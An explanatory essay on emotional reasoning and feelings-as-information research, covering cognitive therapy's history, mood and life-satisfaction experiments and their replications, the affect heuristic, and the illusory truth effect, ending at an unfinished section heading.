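# Emotions are not facts: telling what we feel from what we have evidence for

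## What is the difference between feeling that something is true and having evidence for it?

Emotional reasoning is concluding that something is true because of how one feels. For example, an anxious person infers that there is danger, or a person who feels guilty infers that they have done wrong. The term comes from cognitive therapy, a form of psychotherapy that the American psychiatrist Aaron Beck began to develop in the 1960s, in which patients learn to notice and check their thoughts. Berle and Moulds (2013), in *Emotional Reasoning Processes and Dysphoric Mood*, add that a negative view of a situation counts as emotional reasoning only if the feeling had a disproportionate influence on how the person reached that view. An accountant who reads a firm's books and concludes that it is failing has reached a negative conclusion without emotional reasoning.

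Suppose a manager asks an employee to a meeting without telling her why. She feels dread and concludes that she will be fired. She may be right, since managers do fire people at meetings like this one. But all she knows about the meeting is that it will take place, and her conclusion comes mostly from the dread. If she is fired, that will not show that she reasoned well, just as winning the lottery does not show that someone had good reason to expect to win.

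### Two things in "I feel hopeless"

The psychiatrist David Burns, author of *Feeling Good*, gives several examples of emotional reasoning in *Emotional Reasoning*, the notes to an episode of his podcast. One is "I feel hopeless, so I must be hopeless."

Someone who says "I feel hopeless" is describing a feeling, and nobody is in a better position to know whether they have it. If they say "I must be hopeless", they are claiming that their situation cannot improve. That depends on things they have no special authority about, such as what a doctor can treat or what a creditor will accept. Either statement can be true without the other. A person can feel hopeless a week before things get better, or feel cheerful before opening a hospital letter that says their illness can't be treated.

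Feelings and facts are easy to confuse partly because English often uses the same adjective for a feeling and for a condition that does not depend on feeling, such as "hopeless," "guilty," "safe," "stupid" or "unwanted." A list of sayings from Recovery International (2020), a self-help organisation for people with nervous complaints, includes "I can feel guilty without being guilty," which separates the two uses. Reasoning "I feel sad, so I must be sad" causes no such problem, because being sad consists in feeling sad.

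Berle, Moulds and colleagues, in *Does emotional reasoning change during cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety?*, describe an anxious person who starts from the rule "If there is danger, I feel anxious" and reverses it to "If I feel anxious, there must be danger." Psychologists also call this ex-consequentia reasoning, which means reasoning from the consequence back to the cause. Logicians call the general mistake affirming the consequent, because "if D, then A" and "A" do not together imply D. The anxious person's conclusion would follow only if danger were the sole cause of anxiety, but strong coffee or an unrelated quarrel can cause it too. The employee would feel dread if she knew that the company was about to dismiss her, but she might also feel it because an unexplained summons is unpleasant, whatever the manager has in mind.

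Burns distrusts the inference for a different reason. He argues that all feelings result from thoughts, so if the thoughts are distorted, the feelings will not reflect reality. This argument gives no reason to doubt a feeling when the thought behind it is accurate. Yet Burns goes on to say that the feeling of hopelessness is always based on distortions and is never true. He is thinking of people who attempt suicide because they believe the feeling, and a clinician might understandably speak to them this bluntly, but the claim is too strong as a general statement. A shop owner may feel hopeless about saving her shop and be correct, because the lease has ended and the money has gone. But her feeling does not support the much larger claim that nothing in her life will improve.

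### What people mean by "I feel that"

People use the verb "feel" in several senses, and evidence is relevant to each in a different way. The employee might say any of the following on the evening before her meeting.

| What she says | What she is doing | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel dread about tomorrow." | Reporting an emotion | Her own experience; the purpose of the meeting is irrelevant to whether she feels it |
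| "I feel that the meeting is on the third floor." | Hedging a belief: she thinks so but is not sure | The invitation |
| "I feel that managers ought to say what a meeting is for." | Stating a value | No observation alone, though facts about how unexplained meetings affect people may matter |
| "I feel like calling in sick." | Expressing an urge | Nothing, since she has asserted nothing; she has to decide whether to act on it |

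When an employee says "I feel that they are going to dismiss me", she seems to be reporting an emotion, but she is also making a prediction. If a colleague asks why she thinks so, "that's just how I feel" might explain her dread, but it doesn't answer a question about the company's plans. A rough test is to replace "feel" with "believe". "I believe that they are going to dismiss me" still makes sense, so she has made a claim and can look for evidence. "I feel dread" fails the test, because "I believe dread" doesn't make sense.

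Sometimes a speaker may not know whether "feel" reports a belief or an emotion. A University of Delaware teaching slide, *Cognitive Distortions*, explains "feel" in emotional reasoning as "actually believe", and gives the example of a person who knows that they do a lot at work "but I still feel I'm a failure." If "feel" does mean "believe" here, the person holds two beliefs that are in tension, and reviewing the record of their work might remove one of them. But they may believe only that they do their job well, and feel shame that has outlasted any belief that they are a failure. Reviewing the record would then tell them what they already know. The sentence alone doesn't show which is the case, but asking whether they would bet money on being a failure might help.

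### Affect, claims and evidence

Psychologists use the word *affect* for any felt state that is pleasant or unpleasant, including emotions and moods. An *emotion* is a short response that is about something, such as fear of a dog that has just run up growling. A *mood* lasts longer and has no clear object, so a person can be irritable for a whole Sunday without being irritated at anything in particular. The employee's dread is an emotion because it is about the meeting.

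Some clinicians distinguish fear from anxiety. *Anxiety* (2010), a clinical text, quotes the psychologist David Barlow, who defined fear as an alarm in response to present danger and anxiety as a "future-oriented emotion" in which possible bad events seem uncontrollable and unpredictable. By these definitions the employee is anxious, not afraid, since nothing bad is happening at her desk. She cannot check her feeling by looking at tomorrow's meeting, as someone afraid of a dog could by looking at the dog.

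Affect also differs by cause. *Integral affect* comes from the thing a person is judging, as when someone sniffs a carton of milk, feels disgust and decides not to drink it. *Incidental affect* comes from something else but is present during the judgement, as when a teacher marks the first essay of the morning while still annoyed by a traffic jam. The employee may feel some of each. If she slept badly, part of her dread on reading the message may be left over from the night, and she cannot tell from the feeling alone how much.

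A *claim* is a statement about the world that can be true or false regardless of what anyone feels. "The last bus leaves at ten" and "the company will dismiss me" are both claims.

*Evidence* for a claim is something you are more likely to observe if the claim is true than if it is false. Wet pavement in the morning is evidence that it rained overnight, because pavement is wet more often after rainy nights than after dry ones.

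The definition always involves a comparison, and people tend to make only half of it. Suppose the manager was unusually polite to the employee this morning. A manager about to dismiss someone might well be polite, so the politeness fits her fear. But if the manager would have been just as likely to be polite with a new project to offer, the politeness is no evidence either way. Similarly, the unexplained invitation is evidence of a dismissal only if managers leave out the reason more often when they mean to dismiss someone than when they do not.

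Evidence can also be weak and still count as evidence. Palomar College's *Emotional Reasoning*, a page for students, describes someone who is nervous before an exam and concludes that they cannot have understood the material. It says that "smoke is not firm evidence of fire" and gives the example of a friend who was well prepared for an important exam but still very nervous. The example shows that nerves do not prove ignorance, but the comparison is slightly wrong, because smoke is usually good evidence of fire. Whether exam nerves are evidence of poor preparation depends on whether badly prepared students are more nervous than well-prepared ones, and one friend's experience cannot settle that. Feelings can differ from facts without being worthless as evidence, and philosophers disagree about when an emotion can justify a belief.

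### Where the idea came from

The slogan "feelings are not facts" is older than cognitive therapy. In 1937 the psychiatrist Abraham Low started a self-help organisation in Chicago, Recovery, Inc., with thirty of his patients. *Recovery, Inc* (Higgins and Duggan, 1955), a pamphlet in the form of an interview, includes "feelings are not facts" in a selection of slogans from Low's book *Mental Health Through Will-Training*. A member's blog post, *Facts and Feelings* (2009), quotes a passage in which Low says that feelings "merely pretend to reveal facts." This is good evidence that Low's groups were using the slogan by the mid-1950s, but it does not show that Low was the first to use it.

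People now repeat the slogan without two details of that setting. Low was writing about nervous symptoms, such as palpitations that a patient takes for a heart attack. Higgins, a Jesuit priest who taught the method, explained that members first learned from a doctor's diagnosis that their symptoms were merely nervous. A patient who told himself that his feeling of danger was not a fact therefore already had separate evidence for saying so. A person with new chest pains who has not seen a doctor lacks that evidence, and repeating the slogan does not provide it.

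One reader of the blog post objected that feelings *are* facts, though subjective ones, and gave the full saying as "feelings are not objective facts." That wording is better because it allows for the fact that the feeling exists.

In *Three Myths and Truths about Beck's Early Years*, the historian Rosner (2018) traces Beck's interest in thinking to 1950–52, when he trained under the psychologist David Rapaport, whose circle studied how patients evaluate and make sense of their world. Beck recalled that the turning point came in 1956, when he told a depressed patient that she was really suffering from hostility, as psychoanalytic theory held. She rejected this and told him a series of worries, including that he disliked her and found her boring. The Beck Institute's *Dr. Aaron T. Beck Publist 2026* (2026) lists his first article on thinking and depression, published in 1963, as "Thinking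 and depression". According to Rosner, Beck differed from his teachers because he came to see faulty thinking as the disorder itself rather than as a consequence of unconscious conflict.

In Beck's model, thoughts mainly led to feelings. For example, a patient interprets an event as a rejection and becomes sad. But Beck also noticed that the worse patients felt, the more believable they found their gloomy thoughts. Emotional reasoning is part of this effect of feelings on thoughts, which, as Berle and Moulds complain, cognitive models have tended to neglect. It got more attention once Beck turned to anxiety. In *Anxiety Disorders and Phobias* (1985), Beck and Gary Emery encouraged therapists to discuss with clients how they might be basing their interpretations on feelings instead of facts, and "mistaking feelings for facts" has since become a standard entry in therapy manuals.

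By then the habit was already called emotional reasoning. Burns (1980) published a list of ten distortions, or thinking errors, in *Feeling Good*, and Burns (2014), in *Negative Vs.Positive Distortions*, includes emotional reasoning among the ten, along with errors such as all-or-nothing thinking and jumping to conclusions. Clinics still hand out such lists. Mount Sinai Hospital's *Definitions of Cognitive Distortions* summarizes emotional reasoning as "I feel it, therefore it must be true."

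Sources disagree somewhat about who deserves credit for the idea of emotional reasoning. Burns says in his podcast notes that he coined the term when he drew up the list in the mid-to-late 1970s. Berle and colleagues write that Beck and colleagues identified emotional reasoning as a key distortion, and popular accounts often say Beck introduced it. Both can be true, since one person can describe a pattern and another can name it. Burns's claim to the name rests on his own word, given some forty years later, and a printed use from before the mid-1970s would overturn it. Until one is found, it seems reasonable to credit Burns with the phrase and Beck's circle with the observation.

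### Feelings and wishes

Emotional reasoning is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning, in which a person reaches a conclusion because they want it to be true. For example, a father might want to believe that his son's bad school report is the result of unfair marking, and so conclude that it is. He can do this without feeling any particular emotion at the time.

Fear and wishes usually lead to opposite conclusions. The employee wants to keep her job, so if she reasoned from her wishes, she would decide that the manager wants to talk about the holiday rota. Instead, she reasons from her dread and decides that the company will dismiss her. One quick way to tell whether someone is reasoning from a wish or from fear is to ask whether they would be glad to learn that the conclusion is true.

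The check fails in some cases. When a gambler feels lucky and expects to win, his pleasant feeling and his wish to win both favour that conclusion. To find out which is responsible, we would have to see what he expects on a day when he wants the money just as much but feels flat. A wish can also lead to a gloomy belief. The employee might conclude that she will be dismissed because she would rather expect the worst than have her hopes disappointed. Pointing out that dread is a poor guide to her manager's plans would then miss her reason for holding on to the belief.

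## Why does a feeling seem to be information about the world?

The employee feels as if all her dread comes from tomorrow's meeting, even if a bad night's sleep is causing part of it. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed feelings-as-information theory to explain both mistakes like this one and the many cases in which relying on a feeling works well.

### From a feeling to a judgement

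According to *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010), people often judge something by asking themselves, in effect, "How do I feel about this?" Someone deciding whether she likes a new colleague could go through everything she knows about him, but it is quicker to notice that she feels good when he is around. This usually works, since he may well be the reason she feels good.

Feelings can mislead people because they notice what they feel more readily than what causes it. They take a feeling to be about whatever they are attending to because they see no other reason for it at that moment. In Schwarz's example, Tom feels good when he sees Susan, but the cause may be the weather.

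Tom can make this mistake without conscious reasoning. The psychologist Joseph Forgas thought the theory required people to decide consciously that a feeling is about the thing in front of them. Schwarz replies that people assume this by default, and have to think only to stop assuming it. He cites Siemer and Reisenzein's finding that moods affect judgements more when people are short of time. If using a feeling as information took conscious thought, time pressure should have weakened the effect.

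People stop relying on a feeling when they think of another cause for it. Psychologists call this *discounting*. If the employee remembers that she slept for only three hours, she may decide that her dread is weak evidence about her manager. The reverse, called *augmentation*, can also happen. If she had taken a sedative and still felt dread, she might conclude that the danger must be serious.

People discount a feeling based on what they believe caused it, and they can be wrong about the cause. Schwarz describes a 1985 experiment in which he and two colleagues gave people a frightening message. The message had no effect on the attitudes of people who blamed their fear on a pill's side effects, and it had a stronger effect on people who expected the pill to calm them. The people who blamed the pill were discounting fear that the message had in fact caused.

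People who discount a feeling need another basis for their judgement. If they know a lot about the subject, they can use that knowledge. If they know little, they may guess how much to adjust their judgement, and they tend to adjust too far. For example, an interviewer who knows that an earlier event put her in a miserable mood may blame the mood for all her doubts about a job candidate and rate him too highly.

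What people conclude from a feeling also depends on the question they are trying to answer. Leonard Martin and colleagues asked happy and sad people to list birds. When asked whether they were satisfied with what they had done, happy people took their good mood to mean yes and stopped, while sad people carried on. When asked instead whether they were enjoying the task, happy people carried on and sad people stopped. Similarly, the employee's dread seems to mean yes whether she asks herself if she is in danger or if she cares about her job.

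Schwarz says that integral affect, which comes from the thing a person is judging, provides valid information, by which he means information about the person's own response. If Tom's pleasure does come from Susan, it shows that he likes her, but not whether she would repay a loan. Even if the employee's dread comes entirely from the message, she learns for certain only that the message frightens her.

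### The odd room and the rainy days

Schwarz and Clore published the first two tests of the theory in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In both experiments, they asked people in good and bad moods how satisfied they were with their lives, and gave some of them another explanation for their mood.

Schwarz and Clore ran the first experiment with 61 students in a small, dark, soundproofed room. According to *Mood as Information*, the room had been built for hearing experiments on monkeys, and it had insulation stapled to the walls and one classroom chair. The experimenters said they were studying memory for sounds. They told some students that people in earlier studies had complained of feeling depressed and tense in the room. They told others that people had felt elated there, and they told a control group nothing about how people had felt there.

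The students then listened to piano notes, which they had to recognise 25 minutes later. To fill the time, the experimenters asked each student to describe a happy or sad event from their life in great detail and then answer general questions, including how satisfied they were with their life.

Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied than students who had described a happy one. But this effect of sadness disappeared among students who believed the room made people depressed. Their ratings were no different from those of students whose mood the experimenters had not tried to change. Among students who believed the room made people elated, sadness lowered the ratings even more than usual.

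The second experiment was less artificial. Interviewers telephoned 84 people from a student directory, either on the first two sunny days of spring, after a long grey spell, or several days into a new spell of rain. They pretended to be calling from out of town. In some calls they did not mention the weather, in others they asked about it in passing before the main questions, and in the rest they said that the study was about how weather affects people's moods.

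When the interviewer did not mention the weather, people rated their lives an average of 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), *Subjective wellbeing*. When she did mention it, rain did not lower the ratings. People had apparently realised that the rain was making them gloomy, so they did not treat the gloom as a sign that their lives were going badly.

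### Feelings or memories?

At the time, psychologists had another explanation for why people in bad moods make gloomy judgements. Gordon Bower, Alice Isen and others held that a mood brings matching memories to mind. On this account, a sad person rates her life poorly because she is remembering a failed exam and a broken friendship, not because she is using her sadness as information.

Schwarz and Clore designed the first experiment to favour this rival explanation. The sad students had just spent a long time describing a sad event, so they had sad memories in mind whatever the experimenters said about the room. If those memories were lowering their ratings, the story about the room should have made no difference. It did make a difference, so Schwarz and Clore concluded that the students were relying on the feeling itself.

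This argument doesn't rule out the memory account entirely. Schwarz and Clore accept that people also disregard a thought when they realise that something irrelevant brought it to mind. A student who believed that the room made people depressed might have dismissed her gloomy thoughts along with her gloomy feeling. A mood could also affect judgement in both ways at once, by serving as information and by bringing matching thoughts to mind.

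### Why only bad moods?

In both experiments, people discounted bad moods but not good ones. Schwarz and Clore first suggested that people feel mildly good most of the time, so a bad mood is unusual and makes them look for an explanation. If so, people in an unexplained bad mood should be distracted from other tasks. Schwarz and three colleagues tested this in 1990 by giving happy and sad people strong or weak arguments to consider. Contrary to what they expected, the sad people thought the arguments through and the happy people did not.

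Schwarz therefore changed the theory. He now holds that people take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong with their situation, so they think more carefully and may ask where the mood came from. People in a good mood assume all is well and don't check. If this is right, a gambler who feels lucky is less likely to question his feeling than the employee is to question hers.

The weather study may also have a simpler explanation. Simonsohn (2015) points out in *Rain & Happiness* that the difference came from people being unusually dissatisfied in the rain, rather than unusually satisfied in the sun. If the sunshine had not raised anyone's rating, people would have had no boost to discount when their attention was drawn to it. The groups were also small, averaging about 14 people, so a failure to find discounting in good moods could easily be chance.

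### What happened when others looked for the effect

Later researchers have found much smaller effects of mood on how people rate their lives, and some have found none. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, summarises a review by Yap and colleagues of the older experiments. These had an average of just 11 people in each group, and typically reported that changing people's moods changed their life satisfaction by 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's ratings usually vary.)

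Lucas argues that effects this large are implausible. An experimenter can change life satisfaction ratings only by changing mood, so the effect on the ratings should be smaller than the effect on mood. If a sad film lowers mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the film should lower life satisfaction by only 0.3 standard deviations. But the published effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the effects such procedures usually have on mood.

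Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications, with five to ten times as many people as the originals. Most found no significant effect. The combined estimate was around 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the average in the older studies. Lucas also cites a study by Eid and Diener, who questioned the same people repeatedly over three months. Their moods varied considerably, but their life satisfaction did not.

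Lucas and Lawless examined survey responses from almost a million Americans and found no sign that the day's weather affected life satisfaction. Simonsohn adds that they also checked days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season and found no larger effect.

Feddersen and colleagues found only a tiny effect in Australia. They used about 96,000 interviews from a yearly survey of the same people, so they could compare each person's answers in different weather. When sunshine was one standard deviation above average, people rated their lives 0.012 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Losing a job lowered the rating by about 0.2 points, roughly 17 times as much. At this rate, the difference between the darkest and the brightest day in their data would be about 0.07 points, compared with 1.71 points in the 1983 study.

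Research elsewhere is mostly consistent with this. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, reported a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, and Buscha, in *Does Daily Sunshine make you Happy?*, found that the effects in Britain were generally very small. With this many interviews, researchers can detect effects far too small for anyone to notice in their own life.

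Simonsohn considers three differences that could explain the gap, but there are reasons to doubt each. The original study used days chosen for their effect on mood, while the surveys covered ordinary days. But the original effect came from the rainy days, which fell in the middle of a rainy spell and so were much like the days before them. People in the Australian survey had answered many other questions first, and might already have attributed their mood to something else. But the students in 1983 had also been awake for hours before they were called, and had presumably made many judgments by then. Finally, an effect would have been harder to find if the survey answers had varied more than the students' answers, but they did not.

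He also compares the original effect of rain on people's view of their lives with the effects of other events. The gap of 1.7 points is hard to believe because it is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose husband or wife died.

### Schwarz's reply

In an email to Simonsohn, Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattribution, or mistaking the cause of a feeling, rather than about weather or life satisfaction. The surveys did not even measure mood.

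Schwarz is right that a survey can't show how people use a mood unless it shows that they were in that mood. Denissen (2008), in *The effects of weather on daily mood*, matched the online diaries of 1,233 people to weather station records and found that weather had only a small average effect on mood. The large surveys may therefore provide very little evidence about misattribution.

But this reply creates a problem for the original weather study. If rain barely changes people's moods, it can't have lowered life satisfaction by 1.71 points through mood. Most of that difference is more likely due to chance. People would then have had little real effect to discount, so the apparent discounting would need another explanation too. The reply also doesn't address the findings of Yap and colleagues, who set out to test the effect of mood itself.

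Simonsohn says that the weather results do not disprove the theory. Lucas thinks that people probably do sometimes use their mood in this way, but that it has little effect on how they rate their lives.

Life satisfaction may also be a poor place to look for a large effect. According to Schwarz, people rely less on their feelings when they have other relevant information, and most people know a lot about their own lives. The employee knows almost nothing about tomorrow's meeting, so her feelings should influence her judgment more. This prediction is reasonable, but the replications don't confirm it. To test it, researchers could change the moods of many people and then ask them about some things they know well and others they know little about.

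Feddersen and colleagues tried something similar with their survey. They reasoned that "How satisfied are you with your life?" is a hard question, so people might answer it from their mood, while questions about a job or a home are easier. They found that weather affected answers to the general question but had no clear effect on answers to nine specific ones, and they took this as support. However, the estimated effects of sunshine on job and home satisfaction were slightly larger than its effect on life satisfaction, though less certain. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people treat the two kinds of question differently.

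The 1983 experiments and their replications also concern how people rate their lives, whereas the employee is predicting an event. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* is closer to her case. It reports three studies, of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, in which people thought events that matched their natural mood were more likely. Happy people, for example, thought good weather more likely. But the researchers did not change anyone's mood, and cheerful people may be optimistic by temperament, whatever their mood that day.

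In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers put most people in a good or bad mood, but the moods had little or no effect on what people said about their work, health and personality. It seems that people do sometimes mistake a passing mood for information about something else, but that the effect is usually much smaller than the early experiments suggested.

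### When one feeling answers two questions

A passing mood is usually incidental affect, but integral affect can mislead people too, when they use a single feeling to answer several different questions. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call this use of feeling the *affect heuristic*. (A heuristic is a mental shortcut.)

Their main evidence comes from how people judge risk and benefit. These are separate questions, since an operation can be both dangerous and very useful. If anything, risk and benefit should tend to go together, because people have little reason to put up with a dangerous technology that does no good. But when people rate technologies, they tend to rate the riskier ones as less beneficial.

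Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of something from their overall feeling about it. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, would conclude that it is dangerous and not much use. In one study, they gave people less time to answer, to reduce analytical thinking. The link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit became stronger.

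In another study, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. If people rely on an overall feeling, reading that nuclear power is very risky should make them like it less and so rate its benefits lower. The risk and benefit ratings did generally move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.74. But the researchers calculated this from 12 summary results, one for each combination of three technologies and four kinds of text, which leaves out most of the information about individual people.

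In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Each person rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a text about each, and rated them again. The table shows how the rating that the text did not address, either risk or benefit, changed.

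| What the text said | What people should conclude if they rely on one overall feeling | Average change in that rating |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | The benefit is lower | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | The benefit is higher | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | The risk is lower | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | The risk is higher | −0.14 |

The first three results fit the prediction, but the last does not. One of the texts about low benefits explained that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors. After reading texts like this, people rated the benefits lower, but they did not rate the risks higher. If anything, they rated the risks slightly lower.

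Efendić and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reading that gas can't power a refrigerator may not have made people feel worse about gas, in which case they had no new feeling to rely on. Or people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, and this knowledge may have cancelled out the feeling's effect. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because they didn't measure how the texts made people feel about the technologies.

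That omission also makes the three successful results harder to interpret. They show that information about risk changes what people think about benefit, and vice versa, but not that a feeling is responsible. People might answer as if "risky" meant "bad" and "beneficial" meant "good". Schwarz makes the related criticism that facts which produce a bad feeling about a technology also give people reasons to think badly of it, so it is hard to tell whether the facts or the feeling changed their minds.

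If the explanation is right, the employee could make a mistake even when her dread comes entirely from the message and not from her bad night. She may use her dread to judge how likely the company is to dismiss her, and then use it again to decide that no good could come of the meeting, even if the manager has a new project to offer. She would then mistake one reason to expect the worst for two.

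### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they seem to have opposite effects on how people judge risk. This suggests that feelings do more than make people hopeful when they are pleasant and gloomy when they are unpleasant.

In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safer choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and preferred riskier choices. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people who were already prone to fear or anger and in people whom the researchers had made fearful or angry.

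Lerner and Keltner argue that each emotion comes with a way of seeing the situation, which people then carry over to other matters. A frightened person sees what is coming as uncertain and out of their control. An angry person is sure about what happened and who is to blame, and feels more able to do something about it. Someone who is angry with a neighbour might therefore feel more confident about a medical test, although the neighbour has nothing to do with it.

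This goes beyond the idea that people only ask whether they feel good or bad, but it fits the current version of feelings-as-information theory. Schwarz holds that emotions give people more specific information than moods do. Anger, for instance, suggests that someone has wronged them. He also thinks that people are less likely to apply an emotion to the wrong thing than a mood, because they usually know what they are angry or afraid about. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded, when a person is still irritable but no longer connects the irritation with its cause.

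Lerner and colleagues also tested the idea in a national survey soon after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. They led some people to focus on their fear about the attacks and others on their anger. Schwarz reports that focusing on fear led people to estimate risks as higher and plan more precautions, while focusing on anger had the opposite effect. Everyone had lived through the same attacks, and many people presumably felt both emotions, so the difference came from which one they focused on.

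The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Lerner and Keltner's work dates from a period when, according to Lucas, small samples and flexible analysis often made effects look larger than they were. The survey was less artificial than a laboratory experiment, but people rarely feel as strongly as they did that autumn.

The employee could see the same change in herself over one evening. At six o'clock she is afraid and almost sure that the company will dismiss her. By eight she has started to think about how rude it was of her manager not to give a reason. Now she is angry and thinks the company wouldn't dare, although she has learned nothing new about the meeting.

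## Why can a statement feel true when nothing supports it?

Fear and anger are usually about something in the world, but other feelings are about our own thinking. A name seems familiar, a sentence is easy to follow, an answer feels certain, or the solution to a puzzle arrives with a sudden "Aha!" Psychologists call these metacognitive feelings. They are much fainter than dread, and people often don't notice them as feelings, so a statement that prompts them just seems true.

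By bedtime the employee may have had the thought "they are going to dismiss me" thirty times. The thought now comes to mind immediately and feels like something she has known for a while, even if she has calmed down.

### How repetition makes a statement seem true

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, reported the first experiment on whether repetition makes statements seem true. In three sessions, two weeks apart, college students read 60 statements about politics, sport, the arts and other subjects, and rated how confident they were that each was true or false. The statements were plausible, but so obscure that few students would know whether they were true. Some appeared in every session and others only once. The students became more inclined to think the repeated statements true, whether or not they were, while their ratings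 of the other statements did not change. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*.

The usual explanation is that people take in a statement more easily when they have met it before, notice this ease (called *processing fluency*) but not where it came from, and treat it as a sign that the statement is true. This explanation applies feelings-as-information theory to a feeling of ease instead of a mood.

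There is some evidence that repetition makes a statement easier to read, and that this ease makes it seem truer. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, 81 people judged one-word answers to questions, including some questions they had seen before. They read the repeated questions faster and were more likely to accept the answers to them. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) cites experiments in which people judged statements truer when the colour of the print made them easier to read. Changing the colour doesn't give people a memory of having seen a statement, so ease of reading seems to make statements feel truer even without repetition.

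According to a rival account, the referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links in memory between the things it mentions, and people later judge it true because those links fit together. Both accounts could be partly right, but the referential theory does not easily explain why the colour of the print affects people's judgments.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after the researchers corrected for publication bias because small studies had reported suspiciously large effects. This means a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition did nothing. The effect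 is small, but it has held up much better than the effect of mood on life satisfaction.

The effect of repetition also lasts. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read a set of statements. They found the effect every time, though it shrank with the delay. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer with more repetition, but the second encounter made the most difference. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that people were also more confident in their judgements of repeated statements, whether the statements were true or false.

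Some people are more easily swayed by repetition than others. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, collected 108,600 judgements over 33 days and found that the same people tended to be swayed each time.

These studies measure ratings, and a slightly higher rating is not a firm belief. Someone who moves from "probably false" to "not sure" shows the effect but might never act on the statement.

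### Does knowing the answer protect people?

Fazio and colleagues, in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who knew the right answer. For decades, psychologists had assumed that repetition worked only on obscure statements, like those Hasher and colleagues chose, and so would not sway someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean to think it is the Atlantic. Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes accept a statement because it feels easy to process, and search their memory only when it does not.

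*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this explanation and proposes the opposite order, in which people search their memory first and go by ease only if they find nothing. Both accounts fitted seven older data sets about equally well, so the researchers tested a case where the predictions differ. They showed 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. If ease comes first, repetition should increase belief in obvious falsehoods as much as in plausible ones.

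Repetition had a smaller effect on obvious falsehoods (0.17 standard deviations) than on plausible ones (0.25) or true statements (0.37), and the memory-first account fitted these results much better. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but repetition had about the same effect whether the hints were useful or useless.

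The two sides therefore disagree more about the order of events than about whether knowledge gives full protection. Even if people search their memory first, they sometimes fail to find what they know, and then they can rely on ease instead. The employee may know that her manager calls unexplained meetings every few months and that nobody has yet lost a job at one, but this won't help her tonight if she doesn't think of it.

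### Sudden insight

An "Aha!" is a stronger feeling than ease, combining surprise and pleasure with a sense of certainty. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested whether this certainty can make a claim seem true without evidence. They gave participants statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals" (quoted by Indiana Public Media, 2023). Participants tried to unscramble the word, then judged whether the statement was true. They rated statements as more true when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false, and the effect was largest when they reported an Aha.

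Unscrambling the word "lithium" gives you no evidence about how much lithium weighs. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) then extended the test to broader beliefs in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*. They gave people claims such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. In the first sample, of 1,500 recruits, people rated the truth of the claims 7.21 out of 12 when they had an Aha moment and 6.35 when they did not. A second sample of the same size gave nearly the same result.

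It is harder to show that the Aha caused the difference. The researchers couldn't control who had an Aha, so they asked people about it after each rating. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion might unscramble "illusion" faster, have a stronger Aha and rate the claim as truer. The researchers point out that the most believable claims produced Ahas about as often as the least believable ones. But this compares claims, and it doesn't rule out that each person had more Ahas for the claims they personally believed.

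In a further experiment with randomly assigned groups, one group solved the anagram as part of the claim, and another solved it by itself, then waited ten seconds before seeing the claim. The first group's ratings averaged 6.94. The second group's averaged 5.98, about the same as in groups that rated the claims before solving any related anagram. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the Aha has to occur at the same moment as the claim. However, the people who waited also hadn't filled in the missing word of the claim, and finishing a sentence yourself may make it more convincing, with or without an Aha.

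### Are insights usually right?

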